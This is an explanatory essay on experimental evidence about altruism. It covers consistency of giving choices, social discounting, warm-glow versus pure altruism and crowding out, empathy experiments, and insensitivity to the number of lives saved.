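Eight problems are rather few for judging one person's consistency. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) had 76 Berkeley students make 50 choices each by clicking on a graph of possible payoffs. With so many chances to contradict themselves, only 8 students never did, and all 8 kept all the money. But 54 of the 76 scored above 0.90 for consistency. Of 25,000 simulated students who chose at random, only 12 scored that high, and the average score was 0.60.

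Fisman and colleagues also found that choosing at random would give an average score of 0.91 on eight randomly drawn problems. This makes the near-perfect pass rate in the earlier experiment less impressive, though the later students did well on a much harder test.

With 50 choices per student, Fisman and colleagues could fit a separate utility function to each person. They excluded students who kept nearly everything or scored below 0.80, leaving 45. About half of these cared more about raising the total than about closing the gap between the payoffs, and about a third had the opposite priority. Apart from the 20 students who kept everything, few fitted a simple type exactly.

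In the version that Fisman, Kariv and Markovits published in *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007), some students each divided money between themselves and two strangers. This separates how much someone gives from how they would divide money between other people. For example, someone might keep nearly everything and still want the two strangers to get equal shares of the rest.

The results aren't limited to American students. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave 302 supermarket customers in southern China 22 similar choices. They compared each customer's choices with random reshufflings of those choices, and classed about 79 percent of the customers as approximate utility maximisers. The figure was only 44 percent when the same customers divided 50 yuan between ham and tomatoes. Perhaps a simple rule, such as equal shares, is easier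 to follow when dividing money than when choosing food.

### Edwin passes the test

A student who passes this test behaves as if she were maximising a function of her own payoff and the stranger's. Unless she keeps everything, that function must depend on the stranger's payoff. So we can't claim that generosity is too erratic for utility theory to describe.

But suppose Edwin, who gives to strangers because decent people do, takes part in the experiment. He thinks decent people give away a quarter of what they get, so he always passes on a quarter of his tokens without checking what they are worth to the stranger. His choices pass the test perfectly, and the function with α = 0.75 and p close to 0 fits them exactly, even though it includes the stranger's payoff, which Edwin never looked at. Five of the 45 students whom Fisman and colleagues studied most closely had a p near 0, though we don't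 know whether they reasoned like him.

Rules of this kind may be common. Chen and colleagues cite research by de Clippel and others in which people whose choices looked consistent often relied on rules of thumb that resemble utility maximisation. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, customers who were consistent about giving also tended to be consistent about gambles, with a correlation of 0.41. The score may therefore partly measure how carefully people handle this sort of task, which has little to do with how much they care about strangers.

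Even when people take the stranger's payoff into account, their motive is unclear. They may want the stranger to have the money, enjoy the warm glow of giving it, or be embarrassed to keep it all. Andreoni and Miller tried to limit embarrassment by shuffling the answer sheets and working out the payments in another room. Two experiments from 1996 used a stricter "double blind" procedure, meant to hide each person's gift even from the experimenters. The average gifts were 9.2 percent and 15 percent, compared with 23 percent among Andreoni and Miller's students. The experiments may have differed in other ways, but some of the generosity seems to depend on who might find out.

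Being asked probably also affects how much people give. The students filled in a form with one blank for tokens to hold and another for tokens to pass, which hinted that a decent person might pass some. Presumably few of them gave cash to strangers unprompted. If the total-maximisers counted every stranger's welfare as much as their own, they would send most of their money to people much poorer than themselves. Andreoni and Miller allow for this by letting the utility function vary with features of the situation, such as how anonymous the people are. That seems realistic, but it means that we can't use a weight measured in the classroom to predict what someone will send to a village abroad.

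### The hundredth person on the list

The strangers in these experiments were fellow students or people who shopped at the same supermarket chain, so they were hardly distant. In *Social Discounting*, Jones and Rachlin (2006) studied how generosity changes with social distance. They asked participants to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with the dearest at number 1 and someone they barely knew at number 100. Participants then said how much money they would give up so that the person at number N would get $75.

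The amount fell along a hyperbola:

v = V/(1 + kN)

Here v is what you would give up for person N, V is what you would give up if distance made no difference, and k is how quickly your generosity falls. Suppose V is $75 and k is 0.05. For the 10th person you would give up 75/(1 + 0.5) = $50. The amounts for some other people on the list are:

| Place on the list | Amount given up |
|---|---|
| 1 | $71.43 |
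| 20 | $37.50 |
| 50 | $21.43 |
| 100 | $12.50 |

If a dollar does you and the other person equal good, you give the 10th person a concern weight of about 2/3 and the 100th a weight of 1/6.

The curve is steep at first and then flattens. The amount you would give up falls by about $21 between the 1st person and the 10th, but only about $1 between the 90th and the 100th. If the amount halved every 20 places instead, you would give up only about $2.30 for the 100th person. The difference matters if you extend the curve to people far beyond the list. With k at 0.05, the person in 20-millionth place would get a weight of about one in a million, the same as Vera gives to everyone. But nobody can rank 20 million strangers, and it seems more likely that people put all strangers in roughly the same place.

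Other researchers have found the same shape elsewhere. In China, *What Makes You Generous?* fitted a k of 0.044 to people who grew up in the countryside and 0.074 to people who grew up in cities. Generosity falls to half of V when N is 1/k, which is around the 23rd person for the rural group and the 14th for the urban group. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* used the same task with six groups of people known for extraordinary altruism in real life. These altruists valued distant people's welfare more than a comparison group did, which suggests the curve measures something besides a wish to be polite to researchers.

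A single curve doesn't describe all of someone's concern for strangers, though. *Social discounting of pain* reviews experiments in which people accepted pain to spare an anonymous person they would never meet again. Some even paid more to relieve another participant's pain than to relieve similar pain of their own. If we took those payments literally, the stranger's concern weight would be above 1. Another explanation is that people hate to be responsible for somebody's pain and don't feel responsible in the same way when they keep $75. Either way, a weight estimated from gifts of money may poorly predict how the same person would treat a stranger who is suffering.

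### A thousand dollars for two other people

When someone gives money away, the amount depends on both her selfishness and her partiality towards people close to her. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) separated the two by asking people to divide money they could not keep. In a Gallup survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries, respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or a comparable local amount, between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their own country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. In another question, they divided the money between someone from their own country and someone from anywhere in the world.

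If a person's utility includes the logarithm of each recipient's money, multiplied by a concern weight, she will divide the money in proportion to the weights. If she gives a friend a weight of 0.5 and a stranger 0.25, the friend gets $667 of $1,000 and the stranger $333. She would divide it the same way if the weights were 0.0002 and 0.0001. The survey therefore measures how much strangers count compared with closer people, and a respondent who splits the money equally might never give up a dollar of her own.

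On average, the more distant person got about 37 percent of the money. Country averages ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less generous to the more distant person, which contradicts a popular theory that rich Western societies are unusually impartial. But differences between countries accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation, so where someone lives is a rather weak predictor of how she will divide the money. Around a quarter of respondents split it equally every time, and 6 percent always gave everything to the closer person.

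Cappelen and colleagues asked half of the respondents to do what they thought was morally right, but this changed the average division of the money by less than one percentage point. Many people who favour their friends and relatives apparently don't see this as a weakness, though the result doesn't settle whether concern ought to fade with distance.

The averages give a rough estimate of how much a foreigner counts. Across countries, strangers at home got about 38 percent of the money when the other recipient was someone closer, and people from anywhere in the world got about 37.5 percent when the other recipient was a compatriot. Someone who divides the money this way gives a stranger at home 38/62, or about 0.61, of the weight of someone closer, and gives a foreigner 37.5/62.5, or 0.6, of the weight of a stranger at home. Multiplying the two ratios gives a foreigner about 0.37 of the weight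 of someone closer.

That number depends heavily on the logarithm. If extra money lost its value faster, so that each person's utility was −1/x, we would have to square 0.37 to get about 0.14. We also have to assume that respondents were thinking about weights. Half of the answers were equal splits, which are an easy choice for someone who thinks it's fair to treat two people alike when neither is needier.

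In 11 percent of the survey answers, the closer person got less than half, and Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these respondents or their interviewers had mixed up the two recipients. They reversed the answers of about 7 percent of respondents, and a different correction gave almost identical results. In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchene criticise the wording of the questions, partly for how it separates insiders from outsiders. The two groups can overlap. For example, a random stranger in Poland will probably share a Polish Catholic's religion.

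Still, the answers are somewhat related to what people do. Respondents who split the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had helped a stranger in the past month than those who gave everything to the closer person. In the United States, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann found that people who treat strangers more like friends donate more to global causes but less to local ones. These people also have fewer friends and say they are lonelier.

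## When someone else has already given: do donors want the result or the act of giving?

Someone who donates to a global cause may want people abroad to have clean water, or she may want to be a person who gave it to them. The consistency test can't separate these motives, as we saw with Edwin. Economists try to do so by looking at what donors do when somebody else pays.

Suppose the government taxes Nora $1 and sends it to the charity that repairs wells. If she cares only about how much the charity receives and how much she has left, she should cut her gift from $100 to $99. Both amounts are then the same as before the tax. She liked that combination best then, and the tax hasn't given her any better ones. But if she wants to be the giver, a dollar taken in tax doesn't fully replace a dollar she gives, so she should cut her gift by less than $1.

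Economists call this fall in private gifts crowding out. It is complete if gifts fall by a full dollar for every dollar of tax.

### A function that counts the gift twice

In 1989 the economist James Andreoni proposed a utility function that allows for both motives, and he developed it further in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990). The function depends on what the donor keeps (x), the total that the charity receives (G) and her own gift (g). Her gift counts twice, as part of the total and as her own. The warm glow is the satisfaction she gets from the act of giving, whatever the gift achieves.

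A pure altruist cares about their own consumption (x) and the total amount given (G), but puts no separate weight on their own gift (g). Someone who cares about x and g but not G gives only for the warm glow. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* notes that Andreoni suggested calling such preferences "egoistic". An impure altruist cares about all three.

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use this version of the function:

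U = (1 − r − s) ln x + r ln G + s ln g

Here r is the weight on the result, s is the weight on the act of giving, and ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

Suppose a donor has $46 to divide between herself and a child who needs books, and a foundation has already given the child $4. If r is 0.5 and s is 0, she wants the child to have half of the combined $50, so she gives $21. If we take $6 from her and add it to the foundation's gift, the combined amount is still $50 and she still wants the child to have $25, so she gives $15.

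A donor with r at 0 and s at 0.5 gives away half of what she has, which is $23 before the tax and $20 after it. The table shows both donors and a third, whose r is 0.4 and s is 0.1. In each column, the donor's own money falls from $46 to $40, and the percentage is the share of the $6 tax that she takes off her gift.

| The donor cares about | Foundation's gift rises from $4 to $10 | Foundation's gift rises from $28 to $34 |
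|---|---|---|
| Only the result | $21.00 to $15.00 (100%) | $9.00 to $3.00 (100%) |
| Both | $21.46 to $16.43 (84%) | $14.86 to $11.46 (57%) |
| Only giving | $23.00 to $20.00 (50%) | $23.00 to $20.00 (50%) |

The donor who cares only about the act of giving still cuts her gift by $3, because the tax has made her poorer. So if crowding out is incomplete, we can reject pure altruism, but we can't conclude that the donor cares about the result at all.

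The donor with both motives has the same preferences in both columns, but crowding out is much weaker in the second. When the child has few books, the next one makes a big difference, so the result is most of the donor's reason for giving. Once the foundation has given $28, another book matters less, but she still enjoys giving. By this formula, the result accounts for about 77 percent of her reason for giving her last dollar in the first case and about 58 percent in the second.

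### Books for children after a fire

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues ran an experiment with these amounts of money. They paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child, aged 1 to 12, whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The American Red Cross was already giving such families clothing, toiletries, a meal and help with finding shelter, but nothing to comfort the children. A foundation would pay a fixed amount for books, and the student could add to it. The student knew nobody else would give this child books.

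Each student made six decisions. The foundation gave $4, $10, $28 or $34 when the student had $40, and $4 or $28 when she had $46. The researchers then drew one decision and carried it out. They identified students only by numbered claim checks. One student in each session watched the procedure and went with an experimenter to post the cheques.

The students gave $20.82 on average. One never gave anything, and five always gave everything. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 at the student's expense, her gift fell by 94 cents for each dollar. When it rose from $28 to $34, her gift fell by only 77 cents. These figures slightly understate crowding out, because students can't give less than nothing or more than everything they have. Allowing for this raises the figures to 97 and 82 cents.

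The 97 cents is statistically indistinguishable from a full dollar, but the 82 cents isn't. A researcher who had tested only the low amounts would therefore have concluded that the students were pure altruists, and would have missed the evidence against this at the high amounts.

The evidence that crowding out fell between the two levels is weaker. If it hadn't fallen, a drop as large as the one in the data would still appear about 7 percent of the time. But a second comparison also supports a decline. When the foundation gave more and the student's own money stayed the same, she cut her gift by 64 cents for each extra dollar from the foundation at the low level and by about 42 cents at the high level. Someone who cared only about the act of giving wouldn't have cut her gift at all.

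Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues then estimated the weights. For the students as a group, r was 0.594 and s was 0.021, so the act of giving made up only about 3 percent of their combined weight. The researchers also fitted the function to individual students:

| What the student's gifts suggest she cares about | Students |
|---|---|
| Only the result | 37 |
| Both | 33 |
| Only giving | 8 |
| Too close to all or nothing to estimate | 7 |

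Most of the 33 students with both motives put more weight on the result.

We can check the group estimates by putting them back into the formula, which gives crowding out of about 98 percent at the low level and 90 percent at the high level. The figures in the experiment were 97 and 82 percent. The second prediction is rather high, but the difference is within the margin of error.

#### Other experiments, other answers

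The experiment's design may have encouraged students to focus on the result rather than the act of giving. Each student knew that she alone could add to this child's books, and every decision began with what the foundation would pay, which would draw her attention to the total. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also warn that the estimates may not apply to other causes, and expect them to fit gifts to humanitarian charities better than, say, gifts to a donor's old university.

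Earlier experiments found anything from no crowding out to complete crowding out. In one by Bolton and Katok, a student divided money with another student. They started with $18 and $2, or with $15 and $5, and crowding out was about 74 percent. Some of the variation may come from testing at different levels of funding, but that can't explain why Eckel, Grossman and Johnston found either no crowding out or complete crowding out depending on how they described the tax. A utility function of what the donor keeps, the total and her own gift can't explain this either, because all three are the same under both descriptions.

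In other experiments, a participant's gift doesn't change how much the charity receives. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, describe one by Crumpler and Grossman in which every dollar a participant gave reduced the experimenter's gift to the charity by a dollar. Even so, 57 percent of participants gave something. In another experiment, a charity was going to get £15 in any case, and people worked harder when more effort meant that more of the £15 counted as their own donation.

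These results are hard to explain by concern for the charity's work, but they don't show that participants enjoyed giving. A participant may think that a decent person puts something in the envelope, or may worry that the experimenter expects it. Andreoni and Payne call the warm glow "something of a black box", which could contain sympathy, guilt, social approval or the wish to follow a norm.

### When one gift hardly reduces the need

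According to Andreoni and Payne, if donors cared only about how much a charity receives in total, a very small fraction of the population would give to it. In our example, the donor who cares only about the result stops giving once the foundation has given $40. She would give nothing to large charities, because they already receive millions, yet people do give to them.

But the example is about one child, who can have enough books. If a charity has 10,000 broken wells to repair and another donor pays for one of them, Nora's $100 can do almost exactly as much good as before, so if she still gives it, that doesn't show that she wants to be the giver.

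Suppose each extra dollar does the same amount of good however much the charity already has. A tax is then a better test of Nora's motives than a stranger's gift. She gives until her next dollar is worth as much to her as it is to the charity. If a tax takes $1 from her and sends it to the wells, her original gift is too large by that standard, and she should cut it by $1. So a pure altruist might ignore other donors' gifts and still respond fully to a tax. Anyone who wants to infer Nora's motives from her response to a stranger's gift needs to know how much is left to do.

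Donations outside the laboratory are also harder to interpret, because a charity that receives a government grant may put less effort into fundraising. Donations can then fall even if no donor has decided that her gift is no longer needed.

### A food bank and a brain scanner

A donor who cuts her gift by a full dollar when someone else gives a dollar evidently cares about the total. But she might care about it only because knowing that the child has books pleases her. Crowding out is complete whether she wants the books for the child's sake or for her own. In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) tried to observe that pleasure directly.

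Researchers gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while a screen showed proposed transfers of money to a local food bank. Half of the transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or reject the rest. Afterwards the researchers carried out one transfer of each kind, chosen at random.

Compulsory transfers to the food bank increased activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds when people receive money, food or drugs. Money for the woman herself increased activity in much the same place. Ten of the women responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own, and they accepted 58 percent of the voluntary transfers that would cost them money. The other nine accepted 31 percent. So a woman's responses to the compulsory transfers helped to predict how often she would give voluntarily.

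Voluntary transfers produced more activity than compulsory ones in parts of the same reward system, and the women rated them about 10 percent more satisfying. Harbaugh and colleagues recognized that this could happen even if the women got no pleasure from giving, because a woman who can refuse a transfer she doesn't want should be happier than one who can't. The women refused 55 percent of the voluntary transfers that would have cost them money. When the researchers allowed for the money the women kept by refusing, the difference in activity shrank in some areas but didn't disappear.

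The remaining increase may reflect pleasure in choosing, with little connection to charity. Harbaugh and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same brain areas responded more strongly to rewards that people had brought about themselves. A woman who chose her own lunch might show a similar increase. The sample was also very small, and activity in a region that responds to rewards is indirect evidence of pleasure, because such regions may have other functions.

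Even if we accept that these women enjoyed seeing the food bank gain, we don't know that they gave in order to enjoy it. A psychological hedonist would expect the brain activity in the scanner, but we would also expect it if the women wanted hungry people to eat and were pleased when that happened. Nora's case also differs from theirs because she will never see the well, while the women saw every transfer on a screen.

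### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson looked for a way to separate concern for another person from a wish to end one's own discomfort. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that people who feel empathic concern for someone in need want to help for that person's sake. In-Mind's *Altruism* describes empathic concern as feeling for the other person, as in pity or tenderness, rather than feeling what she feels.

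If Clara wanted only relief from her distress about torture, she could stop reading the news instead of helping the prisoners. *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (Batson, Duncan, Ackerman and colleagues, 1981) describes an experiment based on this idea. Each of 44 women at a university watched Elaine, an actor posing as another student, appear to receive electric shocks. The participant could then offer to take the remaining shocks herself.

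Some participants could leave if they didn't help, but others would have to go on watching. The researchers also varied empathy, by making Elaine seem either similar to the participant or quite different from her. These are the shares who offered to take Elaine's place:

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Most of the women with low empathy helped when they would otherwise have to watch and left when they could, as we'd expect of people who want relief. Most of those with high empathy helped even when they could leave. A reader of lukeprog's *Not for the Sake of Selfishness Alone*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, asked why the high-empathy women helped more often when leaving was easy (91 percent) than when it was hard (82 percent). Each group had only 11 women, so the difference is one person and needs no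 explanation.

A woman who leaves can stop seeing Elaine, but she may still feel guilty all evening, perhaps more so if she had felt sorry for Elaine. She might therefore help to avoid guilt, or because she looks forward to feeling good about it. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) considers both explanations. In a later experiment, Batson's group told some participants that the person they had hoped to help no longer needed it. Those with high empathy were about as pleased by this as by doing the helping themselves. If they had wanted to feel good about being the helper, they should have been disappointed.

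Some psychologists think instead that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the other person, so a woman who sees herself in Elaine might be helping Elaine partly as she would help herself. This fits the experiment fairly well, since the researchers raised empathy by making Elaine seem similar. But it makes little difference to the utility function, because we still have to count Elaine's pain to predict that a woman who could leave will take the shocks instead.

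The top row of the table is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will help distant strangers. We can nearly always stop thinking about people abroad, and we usually feel little empathy for them. Only 18 percent of the women in that position helped, even though Elaine was on a screen in front of them.

### Can you enjoy helping someone you don't care about?

Defenders of altruism often apply Butler's point about food and stones to the warm glow, and say that paying for a well pleases Nora only because she wants the villagers to have water. Andreoni and Payne see some experimental support for this in the economist James Konow's finding that gifts to needier or more deserving people produce warmer feelings. They conclude that the warm glow isn't separate from a donor's concern for the recipient.

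I think this is true of many donors, but it doesn't cover every feeling that economists include under the name. Nora only has to think she ought to give in order to feel relief from guilt, and pride in a donation may require only that her friends admire donors. The people who gave when their gifts changed nothing for the charity were presumably getting or avoiding some feeling of this kind.

Somebody can also care about being a rescuer more than about the person she rescues. A volunteer might train for years to treat a disease and then hear that a vaccine has ended it. She might be a little sorry that she'll never use her training, and we wouldn't think much worse of her for that. But if she is more sorry than glad, she wanted to cure people more than she wanted them to be well. Her pleasure in curing them still depends on their getting better, so they do matter to her in a way, though not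 in the way they would prefer.

A utility function that bases a donor's warm glow only on the size of the gift may be too crude. Suppose Nora gets 3 units of warm glow from giving $100 when she believes it repairs a well, and none when she believes it is wasted. A function that gives her 3 units for any $100 gift predicts that she will keep giving after she learns that the pumps never worked. A better function would make the glow depend on what she thinks her gift does for the villagers. The villagers would then appear in her utility function even if she didn't care about those whom other people help.

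### Two donors who always give $15

Lena and Mona each have $40 to divide between herself and a child, and each sees a foundation give that child $10. Each then adds $15. Lena cares only about the result (r = 0.5, s = 0), while Mona cares only about the act of giving (r = 0, s = 0.375). If these amounts have been the same every year for ten years, either utility function fits both women's gifts perfectly.

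Now suppose the foundation raises its gift to $40 without taking anything from them. Lena is delighted and gives nothing, since the child already has as much as she wanted. Mona is indifferent to the increase and gives another $15, so the child she helps ends up with $55 and Lena's child with $40.

Suppose instead that the foundation's gift stays at $10, and the government proposes to tax each woman $15 and spend it on books, which it can buy cheaply enough to get $20 worth for each $15. Lena would vote for this. She would have $25 left, as she always has, and the child would have $30 worth of books instead of $25. Mona would vote against it, because it costs her $15 and she gets no glow from paying tax. If the tax passed anyway, she would give $9.38 of her remaining $25. Her child would get more than without the tax, and again more than Lena's.

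A modeller who knows only about the ten gifts of $15 can't predict either vote. Measuring crowding out at a single level of funding may not be enough either. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues show that crowding out of 80 percent when others have given $10 fits a donor with r at 0.4 and s at 0.1, but also one with r at 0 and s at 0.8. We could tell these two donors apart by the size of their gifts, since the second gives away $32 of every $40, but only if we already knew that the formula had the right shape.

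We could also ask the women whether they want a choice. Evren and Minardi (2011) argue that someone who gives for the warm glow values the freedom to be selfish, even if she doesn't plan to use it. If an employer proposed deducting $15 from everybody's pay and sending it to the child, Lena wouldn't object, but Mona would want to be able to refuse.

It is less clear how much weight a government should give to Mona's preference. Harbaugh and colleagues point out that there is a reason to encourage voluntary giving if it produces a warm glow and taxes don't. But in their experiment, letting the women choose reduced the food bank's expected payoff by 10 percent, and the people who depend on a food bank probably care more about the food than about the donors' warm glow.

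Most of the students who gave books were more like Lena than Mona. We can't tell which of them Nora resembles, because she has sent the same $100 every spring and nobody has ever offered to repair the well in her place. A modeller who wants to predict how she would vote on a government programme for wells would learn more from one year in which somebody made that offer than from another ten years of her bank statements.

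## Lives in a refugee camp: does concern grow with the number of people?

The students who paid for a child's books after a fire cared mainly about the result, but each could help only one child. Nora's well serves 400 villagers, and in the formula for her concern they count exactly 400 times as much as one. The case for the foreign aid law depended on the same kind of multiplication. When researchers ask people about saving lives, the value they place on it usually grows much more slowly than the number of lives, and sometimes it doesn't grow at all.

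### The same water in two camps

In 1994 more than a million people fled from Rwanda to neighbouring Zaire, where many of them caught cholera. That summer, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being an official in a small developing country and to compare programmes it might fund (*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, 1996). Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 refugees by sending clean water, one to a camp of 11,000 people and the other to a camp of 250,000.

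The students compared each camp separately with a roads programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 to 6 where positive numbers meant they favoured the refugees. The average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. At the end, the researchers asked directly whether it was better to save lives in the smaller or the larger camp. About 44 percent chose the smaller camp, 14 percent chose the larger one and 42 percent had no preference.

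This could be sensible if a little water might start a riot in a huge camp, or if people there might catch cholera again. But only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned infection, and several of those thought it was a reason to help the larger camp.

In a second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive. In a small camp, the plane would raise the supply from 5 to 50 percent of what the sick needed, or from 50 to 95 percent. In a large camp, the increase would be from 5 to 7 percent or from 93 to 95 percent. The average rating was 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. The students would have sent the plane to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large ones 59 percent of the time. These figures leave out students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small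 camp.

Half the questions were about a plane whose equipment had only a 60 percent chance of working. On average it would save 900 people instead of 1,500, but its rating was nearly as high, at 5.33 against 5.67. We shouldn't read too much into this, since nobody told the students that a rating of 6 should mean twice as much good as a rating of 3.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare these results to how we perceive light. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room but hardly any in a bright one, and 4,500 lives may likewise seem like less when many more people are in danger. They call this psychophysical numbing. An article from The British Academy suggests that this numbing depends on which death tolls we are used to. Most deadly events kill only a few people, so we get practice telling small tolls apart but not large ones. If that's right, a medium-sized disaster should seem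 more shocking in Britain, which is unused to mass deaths, than in a country that has had many.

In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the camp studies with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States, with mixed results. Both repeats of the plane study matched the original result. But all three repeats of the first study found the opposite of the original, with people preferring to save 4,500 lives in the larger camp. The size of the camp evidently affects people's answers, but the direction of the effect seems to depend on how researchers ask the question.

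### A fence through the camp

A utility function for someone who rates the plane higher for the small camp can't depend only on the number of people saved, because that number is the same in both camps. It must also depend on the size of the camp.

Suppose aid workers put up fences that divide the large camp into 23 camps of about 11,000 people, and give each a name. The same water now saves the same people in a small camp, so by this function it does more good than before, even though the refugees have gained nothing from the fences.

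One can defend some concern for proportions. If a disease threatens everyone in Nora's village, she might think that saving the last hundred people matters more than saving a hundred people in a city, because the village itself would survive. The village's survival is a fact about the world, so her utility function can include it. This reason is less convincing for a refugee camp, which most residents presumably hope to leave.

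Answers that change when only the question does are harder to defend. In a third study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 165 students imagined running a charitable foundation. Three institutions each wanted $10 million for a treatment, and the students said how many lives each treatment would have to save in a year to deserve the money. About 65 percent required a treatment for a deadlier disease to save more lives. The table shows this group's median answers. The last column shows what the treatments would achieve, which the students learned only afterwards, when they ranked the three.

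| | Deaths last year | Lives the treatment must save | Lives it would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 15,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Disease B | 160,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| Disease C | 290,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

A student who gave these median answers would think that only the treatment for disease A deserved funding. To her, saving 9,000 lives from disease A is worth the same $10 million as saving 100,000 from disease C, so she should prefer saving 10,000 from A to saving 20,000 from C. But when the students saw the three treatments side by side, most ranked C first and A last, in order of the number of lives saved. Only about 16 percent ranked them by the proportion of patients saved. Some students must therefore have given weight to proportions in the first task and ignored them in the second.

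No function of outcomes can fit both of this student's answers, because the number of lives saved, the number of deaths that remain and everything else about the diseases are the same in both tasks.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study of wars that found a similar effect. People who read the total number of deaths judged a war with ten times as many deaths to be only about twice as large. But when the researchers gave the deaths as a daily figure, people's judgements rose almost in proportion to the number.

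### Eighty dollars for 2,000 birds

The best-known example of insensitivity to numbers is a survey about birds by William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked three groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports the answers:

| Birds saved | Average payment | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|
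| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

The survey was part of research on what polluters should pay for damage to places that most people will never visit, a question that became urgent after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989. If a court multiplied these answers by 100 million households, a company that killed 2,000 birds would owe $8 billion, or $4 million per bird, while one that killed 200,000 would owe only a tenth more.

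The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. They name a sum large enough to give them a warm glow, and that sum depends on their income and character but not on the number of birds. Kahneman and two colleagues later proposed another explanation, that people picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. That feeling is the same whether the survey mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000.

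On either view, the answers are a poor guide to damages. Economists who defended the surveys could point to other surveys in which scale did matter. In one about drinking water, people would pay $3.78 to remove a small risk of death and $15.23 to remove a risk about 600 times as large. This is a weak response to scale. At that rate, the risk has to become about 24 times as large before people will pay twice as much.

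A reader of *Scope Insensitivity* objected that people have budgets. If you'd pay $100 to save ten swans, you can't pay $1 million to save 100,000, however much you think they are worth. You might instead offer your fair share, as many people who said they would pay to restore wildlife wanted to do. This is a good reason not to pay $8,000 for 200,000 birds, but it doesn't fully explain why people would pay only $8 more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, unless they thought $80 was already about the most anybody should have to spend on birds.

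Another reader suggested removing the budget from the question by asking people how to spend a fixed amount of money that had to go to charity. The students who ranked the three treatments did almost exactly this, since the $10 million was going to one of the institutions in any case. Most chose the treatment that would save the most lives. Perhaps people care about numbers more than the bird survey suggests, at least when they can compare the numbers and don't have to pay.

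The bird survey also doesn't show that any one person was inconsistent, because each group answered only one question. A woman who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 may value the first 2,000 highly and the rest hardly at all. We could find out by asking her about one pond at a time. After she has paid $80 to cover a pond that kills 2,000 birds, we tell her about a second pond just like it. If she would pay only a few cents to cover that one, her utility function is consistent, with steeply diminishing value. If she would pay another $80, and nearly as much for a third, she is inconsistent, because she values 100 ponds at several thousand dollars when asked about them one at a time but at $88 when asked about them all together.

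### Rokia and three million hungry children

In 1987 the American public sent over $700,000 to help one small child, "Baby Jessica", who had fallen into a well in Texas. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether a single victim attracts more money than many victims do. They paid 121 people at a university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others had statistics, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.

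Half of the participants first read a short lesson about research showing that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The average donations were:

| | Letter about Rokia | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave Rokia less. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter reduced the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In a third, people gave her much less after doing some arithmetic than after answering questions about their feelings.

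Small and colleagues also describe an earlier study of donations to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families. People gave more if the letter said that the charity had already selected a family than if it said that the charity would select one, although neither letter identified the family.

Newer evidence casts doubt on this research. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia experiments, by Maier and colleagues, who found no effect. Maier's group also reanalysed 41 results from earlier identified-victim experiments, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. After this adjustment, the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was about 0.002, or practically zero.

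Kogut and Ritov reported in *The identified victim effect* (2005) that names and faces increase giving when there is one victim but not when there is a group. Other researchers later told 1,835 Americans about either one sick child or eight, said that saving the child or children would cost $500,000, and asked how much of $5 they would give. Names and photographs made no difference to the amount, whether there was one child or eight.

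But the number of children made no clear difference either. People offered about $3 whether the money would help save one child or eight, though each dollar would do eight times as much good in the second case. The $5 limit may have hidden some of the effect, since many participants offered all of it. The claim that seeing a face makes people give more now looks weak, but the claim that they pay little attention to numbers has held up somewhat better.

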